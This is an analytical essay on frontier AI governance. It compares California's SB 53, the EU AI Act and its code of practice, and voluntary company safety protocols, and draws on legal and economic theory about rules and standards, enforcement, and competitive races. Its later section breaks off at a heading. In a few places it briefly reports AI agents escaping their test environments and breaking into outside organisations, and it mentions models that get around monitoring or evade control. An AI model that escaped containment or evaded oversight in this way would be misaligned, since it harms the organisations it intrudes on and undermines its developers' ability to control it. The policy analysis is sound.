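# Broad AI regulation, specific rules and company safety protocols: which protects better against unpredictable risks?

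## Two separate choices: specific or broad, voluntary or binding

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly act as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Researchers and governments worry about severe harms, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that their developers can no longer control. Some companies responded by writing their own safety policies. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. The US federal government has opposed state regulation of this kind and kept its own scheme voluntary, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

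Requirements for AI developers differ in how precisely they spell out what a developer must do and in what happens to a developer that ignores them. These two features can vary independently, since a law can be vague and a company can promise something exact. People often mix them together by describing the choice as one between broad regulation and company protocols. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines the first feature at length and deliberately leaves the second aside as a separate dimension.

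### Rules and standards

On a motorway with a limit of 70 miles per hour, drivers know in advance what the law forbids, and a speed camera can catch anyone who breaks it. If the law instead required them to drive at a reasonable speed, they would have to weigh the fog and traffic for themselves, and a police officer or a court would decide afterwards whether they had judged well.

A specific rule, such as a speed limit, sets out in advance what is required, as a number, a list or a prescribed test. A broad standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, states a goal or a quality of conduct, and people settle what it means when they apply it. Schuett and colleagues call broad standards "principles". In their account, policymakers determine a rule's content when they draft it, whereas under a principle the regulated company works out what to do and the regulator then checks whether its conduct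 fits.

Most real requirements fall between specific and broad. One example rule from Schuett and colleagues requires developers to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. It specifies what developers must do and when, but not which capabilities count as dangerous or which test is good enough. Schuett and colleagues recommend judging specificity one requirement at a time, because a single law usually contains requirements that vary widely in precision.

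### The four combinations

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, and AI policy has an example of each.

- A specific voluntary promise: in June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the federal government access to models before release, as CSIS recounts. A company that promises such access has promised something easy to check, because either government testers had the model before the public did or they didn't.
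- A vague voluntary promise: twenty leading AI companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. CSIS counts these among the lightest frameworks it compared, and reads them as a sign that companies want room to decide according to their own products and business models.
- A specific law: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state.
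- A broad law: the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The article that imposes this duty gives no figure for how much mitigation is enough.

Treating these as separate choices helps when interpreting evidence. If a precise law works better than a vague promise, the reason might be the threat of penalties or the precision, and we cannot tell which from the comparison alone.

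### What a company safety protocol contains

Much of the argument about voluntary measures concerns company safety protocols, also called frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, AI developers set out how they will find, measure and limit severe risks. The core is usually a plan to apply certain protections before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability.

A company safety protocol starts from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would change the level of risk, such as giving expert-level help to somebody making a biological weapon. Anthropic modelled its thresholds on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. The protocol then sets out the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold, and when the company will run them. It also matches safeguards to each threshold. These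 may include monitoring for misuse, or stronger security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. Finally, the protocol should settle who inside the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether anybody outside has a say.

Each of these parts can be specific or broad. One company might commit to a named test and a pass mark, while another promises "appropriate" evaluation. A company protocol may also be either voluntary or legally binding, however specific it is.

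### Enforced self-regulation and SB 53

A legislature can make a safety protocol binding by requiring the company that wrote it to publish and follow it. This mixed case is called enforced self-regulation.

The clearest AI example is California's SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability.

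The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use of its models. The company largely decides what to say about each topic. It can also change the framework, provided that it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. How tightly the law binds a company therefore depends on the wording of its framework. A company that commits to two independent tests before each release but runs only one can be penalized, whereas a violation is much harder to prove if the company describes its testing in general terms.

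The rest of the act works in two tiers. A frontier developer is one that trains, or has started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The requirements for a framework and fuller risk summaries apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

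A single clause can mix the types. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. The three-month default is specific, "reasonable" is a broad test for departing from it, and the company chooses the alternative schedule.

### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The EU reached a similar mixture in a different way. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, lists four things providers of these models must do: evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate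 systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

Much of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the four duties and show the Commission that it does so by "alternative adequate means". CSIS calls the arrangement co-regulation because it combines a voluntary code with binding law.

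For incident reporting, the code turns the broad standard "without undue delay" into deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harms such as damage to health or property. But it lets companies set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must define risk tiers, justify their criteria for acceptable risk, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. They must also estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier that their models have reached so far.

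| Type of content | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Lines at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; yearly review of the framework | Presumption at 10^25 operations; the code's incident deadlines; framework confirmed at least two weeks before a model goes on the market |
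| Broad | "Foreseeable and material" risk; ban on "materially false or misleading" statements | Mitigation of systemic risks; "adequate" cybersecurity; a "state-of-the-art" framework |
| Left to the company | Capability thresholds, tests, safeguards, internal governance | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, points that trigger extra tests, safeguards for each tier |

The EU duties became binding in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now demand information and access to models, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement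 Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's $1 million cap is far lower, at about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, plans to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues rather than fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office will use its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough. Limited staffing may also restrict enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget too small for the job. This matters more for broad duties than for deadlines, because someone has to judge whether a company's mitigation was good enough.

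The first test of these powers is under way. In October 2026 the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents from both companies had left their test environments and broken into outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. Lawyers disagree over whether the Act's exemption for research covers what happened. If it does, there is a gap, meaning harmful conduct that a requirement does not reach. The gap would exist even though the four duties are broad, because a broad duty applies only within the scope of the law that contains it.

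### Unpredictable risks and two kinds of bad actor

Here, an unpredictable risk means a kind of harm that nobody had described precisely enough to write a rule about before it occurred. It need not be a complete surprise. California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among their concerns when they passed SB 53. But people can foresee such categories of harm without knowing which safeguard will fail or what a model will do after that failure.

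Part of the difficulty is technical. Schuett and colleagues note that capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably during training, although some researchers dispute how real the effect is. A law requiring special precautions before anyone trains a model with a certain ability is hard to apply, because the developer may not know in advance that the model will have it. Thresholds based on computing power avoid this problem, but they don't measure danger directly.

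The definitions in both laws also depend on foresight. SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, which leaves more room for a harm that nobody expected but that has now happened. Some specific rules don't need to describe the harm at all. A precise record-keeping rule, for example, can help investigators with a type of accident that no legislator imagined. The EU code's drafters point out that information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of it, and conclude that companies should keep track of this information beforehand.

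"Bad actor" also covers two different parties. One is the outsider who misuses AI, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank. SB 53 and the EU duties described above fall on developers, so they affect this person only indirectly, through developers' safeguards. A specific requirement may give outsiders information, because they can study published safeguards. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies redact their documents to protect cybersecurity or public safety.

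The other kind of bad actor is a regulated company that meets the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, which a precise rule can make easier. Brookings reports that some observers worry developers will keep their training runs just under the 10^26 threshold. Specific rules could give an edge to such companies but not to outsiders, or the reverse, and each claim needs its own evidence. Some AI harms involve neither kind of bad actor. SB 53's findings list malfunctions alongside malicious uses, and a model can malfunction at a company that is trying hard to comply.

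### What would count as better protection

One arrangement protects better than another if it leads to fewer or milder incidents, earlier detection, or faster correction. Safeguards in a company protocol are mainly meant to prevent incidents, SB 53's reporting deadlines are meant to speed up detection, and the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is meant for correction. Detection and correction may matter more than usual for unpredictable risks, because nobody can design a safeguard against a failure that nobody has thought of.

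The measures can also move in opposite directions. A strict reporting law may raise the number of known incidents while reducing the harm they do, because companies and officials learn of problems sooner. Under a purely voluntary system, the number may stay low because companies don't report incidents.

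## Theory: when specific rules protect better and when broad ones do

Someone has to work out what a legal requirement means. Legislators can do this beforehand by writing a specific rule, or leave it to companies and courts by setting a broad standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow treated the choice between the two largely as a question of when this work takes the least effort.

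### When a rule is worth writing

Rules usually cost more to create than standards, because the drafters have to investigate the conduct and settle the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, because anyone who wants to comply has to guess what a court will later require, often with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to decide each case on its facts.

Suppose a rule on incident reporting costs $2 million to research and draft, while a standard costs $200,000. Each time a reporting question comes up, applying the rule costs $1,000 and applying the standard costs $10,000. The rule saves $9,000 per use, so it recovers its extra $1.8 million after 200 uses. If only five questions come up, the standard is far cheaper. The cases also have to be similar, because a rule that fits only one case in ten takes ten times as long to recover its cost.

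Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and uniform. In frontier AI, incident reports and record-keeping come closest to this. The question of whether a company can safely run a new kind of agent on its own computers comes up less often, and the facts differ each time. Few companies train frontier models, which somewhat favours standards. But this calculation leaves out the harm itself, and a rule that only six companies ever use may still be worth writing if it prevents one disaster.

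Kaplow also argued that people who can easily find out how a rule applies to them are more likely to comply than people who must predict how a standard will be applied. An employee who discovers an incident can look up a 15-day deadline, but has to judge what counts as "undue delay".

Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow traced much of this problem to the rules' simplicity, which he treated separately from whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A detailed rule can fit the facts better than a standard that courts apply crudely. But drafters of AI rules can only add useful detail about what they have foreseen.

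### How much do the drafters have to foresee?

Suppose, for illustration, that a specific rule prevents 80 percent of the harms its drafters foresaw and none of the others, while a broad standard prevents 50 percent of all harms, foreseen or not. Which one prevents more harm then depends on the share of harms that the drafters foresaw. If that share is *f*, the rule prevents 0.8*f* of all harms. It beats the standard only if 0.8*f* is greater than 0.5, so *f* must be above 62.5 percent.

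With 70 of 100 harms foreseen, the rule prevents 56 and the standard prevents 50. The rule loses this lead once only 7.5 of the 70 foreseen harms, or about 11 percent, have shifted into forms it doesn't list. This may happen because bad actors switch methods to avoid the rule or because the technology changes.

The result also depends on how much damage unforeseen harms do. If each does twice as much as a foreseen one, the drafters must have foreseen about 77 percent of harms, rather than 62.5 percent, for the rule to protect as well as the standard. However, the standard's 50 percent assumes competent oversight. If weak oversight cuts it to 20 percent, the rule protects better whenever the drafters foresaw more than a quarter of the harms.

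Legislators can also use both. The last column below assumes that the rule covers the foreseen harms and that the standard prevents half of the rest.

| Harms foreseen, out of 100 | Prevented by the rule alone | Prevented by the standard alone | Prevented by the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 50 | 77 |
| 70 | 56 | 50 | 71 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 65 |

The combination performs best in every row, although it costs more to run and the regulator has to divide its attention. It protects better than the rule alone only if judges still apply the standard to companies that have obeyed the rule, rather than treating obedience as proof of reasonable care.

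### Laws that nobody can finish writing

Pistor and Xu (2003) argued in *Incomplete law* that drafters can never cover every harm by adding detail. They define a law as complete only if it unambiguously specifies every potentially harmful action. A law can be incomplete because it omits some of these actions, or because it uses open-ended terms whose boundaries nobody can state in advance. More precise drafting fixes the vague terms but not the omissions, so even a highly specific law is incomplete.

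Pistor and Xu's argument builds on a familiar point from the economics of contracts, that the parties can't provide for everything. Laws are even harder to make complete because they apply to many more people, for longer, and to a wider range of cases. Pistor and Xu also expected law to be especially incomplete in fields where technology changes fast, since legislators write each solution for an older problem.

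A legislature can reduce the problem by making law for one case at a time. Several American states once created companies by passing a special act for each. This produced a heavy load of bills and allegations of corruption, and Delaware banned the practice in its constitution in 1897. The frontier AI frameworks that SB 53 requires are similar in that each covers a single developer. Each can therefore fit its developer's systems closely, but the developer itself writes the terms.

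Since gaps will remain, someone needs the authority to interpret existing law and extend it to new cases, which Pistor and Xu call residual lawmaking power. Courts have this power but act only after someone brings a case. Regulators can monitor companies, open investigations and stop conduct on their own initiative. Pistor and Xu concluded that regulators do better than courts where the law is highly incomplete and the risky actions are standard enough to recognise and could greatly harm outsiders. Otherwise they preferred courts. They found support in the history of financial markets in England, the United States and Germany, where regulators that could both extend the law and act on their own initiative emerged after court enforcement had proved ineffective.

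In a companion working paper, *Law enforcement under incomplete law*, Pistor and Xu (2002) noted that proactive enforcement is expensive and may stop activities that would have been beneficial.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about harm to outsiders, but only partly meets the one about recognisable actions. A regulator can identify a large training run or a public release and ask for evidence at those points. It would have more trouble recognising in advance an action by an agent that nobody has seen before. This favours giving a regulator power over training and release, with broader duties enforceable afterwards for whatever it misses. The EU has gone further in this direction than California, where the attorney general has to sue to recover a penalty under SB 53.

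Pistor and Xu assumed that legislators, judges and regulators all try to serve the public. They set aside regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. This omission matters a lot for AI, because regulators depend on AI companies for much of their information.

### Why principles can give more certainty than rules

In most of the theory so far, rules are at least more predictable. The Australian regulation scholar John Braithwaite disputed this in *Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002). He argued that rules give more certainty where conduct is simple and stable, but that principles give more where it is complex, changing and financially important.

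Tax law is the clearest example of how precise rules can produce uncertain outcomes. When a company finds a transaction that the rules don't cover, legislators add another rule, and advisers design a transaction that falls just outside it. After enough rounds, the law contains so many overlapping rules and exceptions that even an expert can't say which of them a court will apply. A principle such as "transactions whose main purpose is avoiding tax don't reduce the tax owed" may give a more predictable answer, provided the people applying it understand it in roughly the same way.

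In a companion paper, *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite recommended keeping specific rules under a few binding, overarching principles, including a general principle against tax avoidance. Legislators would write perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common business arrangements and explain how each set serves the principles. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes precedence, so the rules show how the principles apply without limiting the duty they impose.

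This addresses the problem with the combined approach in the table above, because obeying a rule would no longer be a complete defence. An AI law like this might require developers to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and the law itself would list suitable tests for common types of model. A developer that passed every listed test but knew of an unlisted danger would still be breaking the law. The EU's combination of binding duties and a voluntary code of practice is somewhat similar.

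The certainty in Braithwaite's theory, though, depends on judges, practitioners and the wider community developing a shared sense of what the principles require, and he recognised that judges might drift back to putting the rules first. Frontier AI has almost none of the case law that tax lawyers have built up over generations, so for now a duty to mitigate systemic risk is probably less certain than his theory would eventually make it.

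### What vagueness does to a company's caution

Until a shared understanding of a vague rule develops, companies have to decide how careful to be without knowing how much care a court will require. Calfee and Craswell (1985) modelled this decision in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* and found that vagueness can make companies either too careful or not careful enough.

In their model, a company chooses a level of risky activity *x*. It gains a benefit B(*x*) and imposes an expected loss L(*x*) on others. F(*x*) is the probability that a court will set the legal limit below *x* and make the company pay for the whole loss. The company therefore expects to receive

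B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*).

Let *s* be the level of activity that is best for society, where a little more risk would add exactly as much loss as benefit. Starting from *s*, the company's private gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(*s*)]L′(*s*) − F′(*s*)L(*s*),

where the primes denote rates of change. The left-hand term is the part of the extra loss that the company expects to escape paying, and it encourages carelessness. The right-hand term is the cost to the company of being likelier to lose in court, in which case it pays for everything. That encourages excessive caution. Whichever term is larger decides which way the company errs.

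Suppose a developer is considering another round of testing that costs $20 million. Without it, the expected harm is $100 million and the chance of liability is 60 percent, so the developer expects to pay $60 million. The testing reduces the expected harm only to $90 million, but it impresses judges and cuts the chance of liability to 20 percent, so the developer expects to pay $18 million. The developer would spend $20 million to save $42 million in expected liability, even though the testing prevents only $10 million of harm.

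Now suppose the testing would reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $70 million, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer has done it. The chance of liability is 40 percent either way, so testing reduces the developer's expected liability by only $12 million, from $40 million to $28 million. The developer therefore skips a $20 million test that would have reduced expected harm by $30 million. Under a vague standard, developers have more reason to take precautions that a court can see, which may not be the most useful ones.

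In the model, risk aversion also makes companies more cautious. Companies are most likely to take too little care when the right level of care would almost eliminate the risk, because little expected loss then remains for them to pay. Many people would describe catastrophic AI risk as one that the right level of care would almost eliminate. The incentive for extra caution depends on the assumption that a company can pay for the entire loss, which no developer could do after a large enough catastrophe.

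Calfee and Craswell also considered fixed fines, which are closer to what SB 53 uses. The right fine equals the extra expected harm from a small increase in risk, divided by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. If skipping a test adds $10 million to the expected harm and raises the chance of a fine by 20 percentage points, the fine should be $50 million. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so skipping the test would add only $200,000 to the expected fine for a single violation. Bad publicity and private lawsuits could add to the company's expected losses, but the fine alone would hardly affect its decision.

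Vagueness is also bad for companies that intend to comply. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov pointed out that greater uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to reject a company's efforts to comply, while the company gains nothing by far exceeding the requirement. The company can recover little of this loss by adjusting its efforts. Baker and Raskolnikov therefore expected large, well-advised corporations to accept less favourable rules if those rules were clear.

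### Do specific rules give bad actors an edge?

The claim that specific rules help bad actors combines three mechanisms. People can learn from a published limit how far they can go without breaking the rule, only those who comply bear the compliance costs, and outsiders can study the safeguards a company discloses. These mechanisms affect different people, and not all of them depend on whether a requirement is specific.

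A published limit mainly helps companies that want to obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The damage depends on how closely the limit tracks the harm. A driver who slows to 69 miles per hour to avoid a fine has done what the legislators intended, and so has a developer that reports an incident on the fourteenth day instead of the fifteenth. SB 53's compute threshold tracks harm less closely, since a model trained just below it may be nearly as dangerous as one trained just above. Tax planners have long exploited limits like this.

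Broad standards can favour a different kind of bad actor. A cautious company that can't tell where the line is may stay well away from it, while a bolder competitor goes ahead and prepares to argue that its conduct was reasonable. So the fact that companies can work around a published line is a reason to replace poor proxies or back them with a principle against avoidance, but it doesn't show that vague duties are safer in general.

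The argument about compliance costs has less to do with precision. Any requirement, including a broad duty or a voluntary promise, puts honest companies at a disadvantage if their competitors can ignore it. Precision can help by making cheating easier to detect. Suppose compliance costs $20 million. If inspectors catch half of the companies that cheat on a precise rule, a penalty above $40 million makes cheating unprofitable. If they catch only one in five of those that violate a vague duty, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. A precise rule can still waste money by requiring the same costly test for safe and dangerous models.

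Criminals who misuse AI don't bear a developer's compliance costs under either type of requirement. They could benefit indirectly if regulation slowed the people defending against them, or if it pushed customers towards developers the law doesn't cover. Both effects depend on how much the rules demand and whom they cover.

Disclosure does help outsiders. A criminal who learns that a company screens requests for a particular list of chemicals also learns something about what it doesn't screen for. But specific rules don't necessarily require more disclosure than broad ones. A regulator can set an exact security requirement and let companies keep their methods confidential, while a broad transparency duty might expose a great deal. Secrecy is also less useful if attackers can easily test a system. Someone who can send a model thousands of requests will learn many of its limits from its refusals,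 whatever the company publishes. Secrecy helps most when each attempt takes substantial resources or is likely to expose the attacker, as with stealing a model's weights.

### Announced and secret enforcement

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, showed that whether inspectors should hide what they plan to check depends on how many inspectors there are and how much people gain by breaking the law.

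Suppose ten police officers can each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is 100. If the police keep their locations secret, a driver has a 10 percent chance of meeting an officer on any given mile, so the expected fine is 10. Drivers who gain less than 10 per mile from speeding obey the limit everywhere, and those who gain more speed everywhere. If the police announce their locations, drivers who gain less than 100 per mile slow down on the ten patrolled miles and speed on the other 90. Announcing therefore works better for drivers who gain between 10 and 100 per mile, while neither policy deters those who gain more than 100.

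In general, with *G* officers, *Z* miles, a fine of *K* and a gain from speeding of *V*, announcing beats complete secrecy when

*KG*/*Z* < *V* < *K*.

Real drivers differ in how much they gain from speeding, which makes secrecy look better. Announcing protects 10 percent of the road, while secrecy protects all of it from drivers who gain less than 10. Secrecy therefore prevents more speeding as long as those drivers do more than 10 percent of the driving. Announcing has the greatest advantage when nearly everyone is hard to deter.

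Lazear also considered partial announcements, such as the police revealing that all ten officers will be somewhere on a particular 50-mile stretch. The chance of meeting one there is 20 percent and the expected fine is 20, so everyone who gains less than 20 from speeding obeys the limit on that half of the road. In Lazear's real example, the California Highway Patrol announced before the July 4 weekend in 2004 that it would target drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

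An AI regulator faces a similar choice if it has ten inspectors and 100 duties to enforce. If fines are small and companies gain a lot by cutting corners, it may do better to name a few checks and carry them out every time. With higher fines, the same staff can deter violations while keeping secret which duties they will check. To deter a driver who gains 50 everywhere, the police need 50 officers if the fine is 100, but only ten if it is 500. A regulator could also vary its effort over time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) found in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that the best strategy for minimising crime can include occasional random periods of intense police surveillance.

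The assumption that complying with an announced check does some good doesn't carry over easily to AI. Obeying the limit on a patrolled mile makes that mile safer, and a student who learns only the material on the test has still learned something. But a developer that trains its model to pass a published safety test may have changed the model's answers on that test and little else. Announcing the exact test would then protect nothing. It makes more sense to announce which danger an evaluator will examine and keep the test questions secret.

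### Starting with principles for frontier AI

Most of these considerations also appear in the approach to regulating frontier AI that Schuett and colleagues proposed in 2024. They considered how specific requirements should be, and who should specify them, for nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security for model weights and monitoring for misuse. They concluded that policymakers should start mainly with binding principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and more should probably become rules over time.

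Schuett and colleagues listed seven assumptions behind this advice and said relying more on rules might be better if these proved wrong. More than two years later, some of the assumptions have held up better than others.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks evolve quickly | Still holds, as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents suggest |
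| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Holds for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Weaker for incident reporting, which now has legal deadlines |
| Developers are in the best position to improve safety practices | Probably holds, since they know their unreleased models best |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still holds. A developer would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe |
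| Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | Partly out of date since the Commission gained its new powers, although staffing may still be a limit |
| Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old |
| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Plausible for the large companies that carry the heaviest duties |

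The case for principles now depends mostly on whether regulators can judge company practices. A regulator that lacks expertise will write poor rules, which favours principles, but it may also fail to notice inadequate safety work. The legal scholar Cristie Ford, writing after the global financial crisis, defended principles-based securities regulation on the condition that regulators have enough people, information and expertise to act as a counterweight to industry. In Lazear's model, announced checks likewise work better where enforcement is thin. The proposal from Schuett and colleagues is strongest if regulators can recognise bad practice even though they couldn't have written down good practice beforehand. That is plausible because criticising a company's safety case is usually easier than designing one, but it is less plausible if the company controls most of the evidence.

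The assumption that developers can handle uncertainty is also less reassuring than it looks, because companies may press for precise rules once enforcement starts. Baker and Raskolnikov's argument suggests that large companies would give up some favourable terms to get clear rules, whereas CSIS read the voluntary Seoul commitments as a sign that companies want room to decide for themselves. Both could be true, since vagueness poses little risk to a company in a promise that nobody can enforce, but much more in a law with fines of up to 3 percent of turnover. If companies do press for precise rules, they will have good reason to ask for ones that they already meet.

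The theory suggests that deadlines for reporting incidents, record-keeping and basic security measures should become rules first, because they recur in similar forms, inspectors can check them, and they remain useful when the harm itself is a surprise. Fixed limits on model capabilities are harder to justify at this stage, because drafters would have to foresee which capabilities will turn out to be dangerous.

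## Theory: the case for company protocols and the case for binding law

Somebody has to decide what happens to a company that ignores a requirement, whether the requirement is precise or vague. People who favour voluntary protocols mostly argue that developers understand their own systems best and can change their practices quickly. The argument for binding law is that companies have an incentive to skip precautions, because one that pays for them may lose ground to one that doesn't.

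### What companies can do faster than legislatures

A developer's staff work with a new model before almost anyone outside the company sees it. They know which tests gave odd results and which safeguards were hard to maintain. If they discover that a model can get around a monitoring system, the company can rewrite its protocol within weeks. Legislation can take much longer. California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and the state had no such law in force until SB 53 took effect 16 months after the legislature's vote.

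Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that in the four years before mid-2026, AI went from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the leading developers' software. Legal definitions can go out of date just as quickly. A commentary in Lawfare warned that the definitions of AI in many state and federal bills may not cover future models.

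Protocols also let companies try out practices that legislators can later copy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (the set of proposals, not Amodei's essay of the same title) points out that developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily and that California and New York now require it. CSIS found that the same requirement recurs in American bills and international measures. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, may also be moving from voluntary practice toward law. Amodei proposed them in September 2026, Anthropic adopted them on its own, and a White House accord then recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

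But companies try out the practices they can adopt without seriously harming their business, so legislators who wait for a voluntary example may never see one of a precaution that would make a developer lose its lead. The ability to change protocols quickly also has a drawback, because a company under pressure from a rival can loosen its protocol as quickly as it tightened it.

### Why competition punishes the careful firm

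Suppose two firms are racing to build the same kind of AI system, and each can be careful or careless. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are careless, each earns 2, because accidents and public distrust reduce their profits. If only one is careless, it reaches the market first and earns 4, while its careful rival earns 1. The table gives one firm's earnings.

| This firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
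|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Careless, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Careless, with a fine of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, each firm gets 1 more by being careless than by being careful, whatever its rival does. Both firms are therefore careless and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the firms promise each other to be careful, their payoffs don't change. Each firm would still earn more by breaking the promise, and each knows that the other would too. If the law imposes a fine of 2 for carelessness, a firm earns more by being careful whatever its rival does. It earns 3 rather than 2 if the rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival is careless. Both firms therefore choose care, so neither pays the fine, and both earn more than they did without the law.

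The fine has to be likely as well as large. If the regulator catches only half of careless firms, the expected fine is 1, which just cancels the gain from carelessness. The law also has to cover both firms. If only one of them faces the fine, that firm stays careful and earns 1, less than it earned before the law, while its careless, unregulated rival wins the race and earns 4.

A pledge can still work if companies lose something by breaking it. Suppose customers and recruits prefer careful companies, and this preference adds 1.5 to each careful firm's payoff. Against a careful rival, a firm then earns 4.5 by being careful and 4 by being careless. Against a careless rival, it earns 2.5 by being careful and 2 by being careless. Each firm therefore does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so no law is necessary. This is roughly the mechanism that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace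 the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Amodei is an interested party, however, and the mechanism only rewards precautions that recruits and customers can see. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition pulls the other way, and now asks for legislation as well.

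Repeated competition can also deter cheating. Suppose the same two firms compete every year, and each would respond to cheating by being careless forever. A firm that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so it gains overall only if the chance of the competition continuing for another year is below one half. The threat is a weaker deterrent in an industry where executives think a single advance could settle who leads than in an ordinary one. It also fails if a firm can be careless in its own laboratories without anyone noticing.

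Real companies don't know their payoffs this precisely, and nobody has measured whether frontier AI has the structure of the example. But people inside the industry describe it in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, not to slow it down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explicitly uses game theory to describe the situation.

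OpenAI supported the statement as a company. It said the world would at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Commitments that companies choose but cannot freely break

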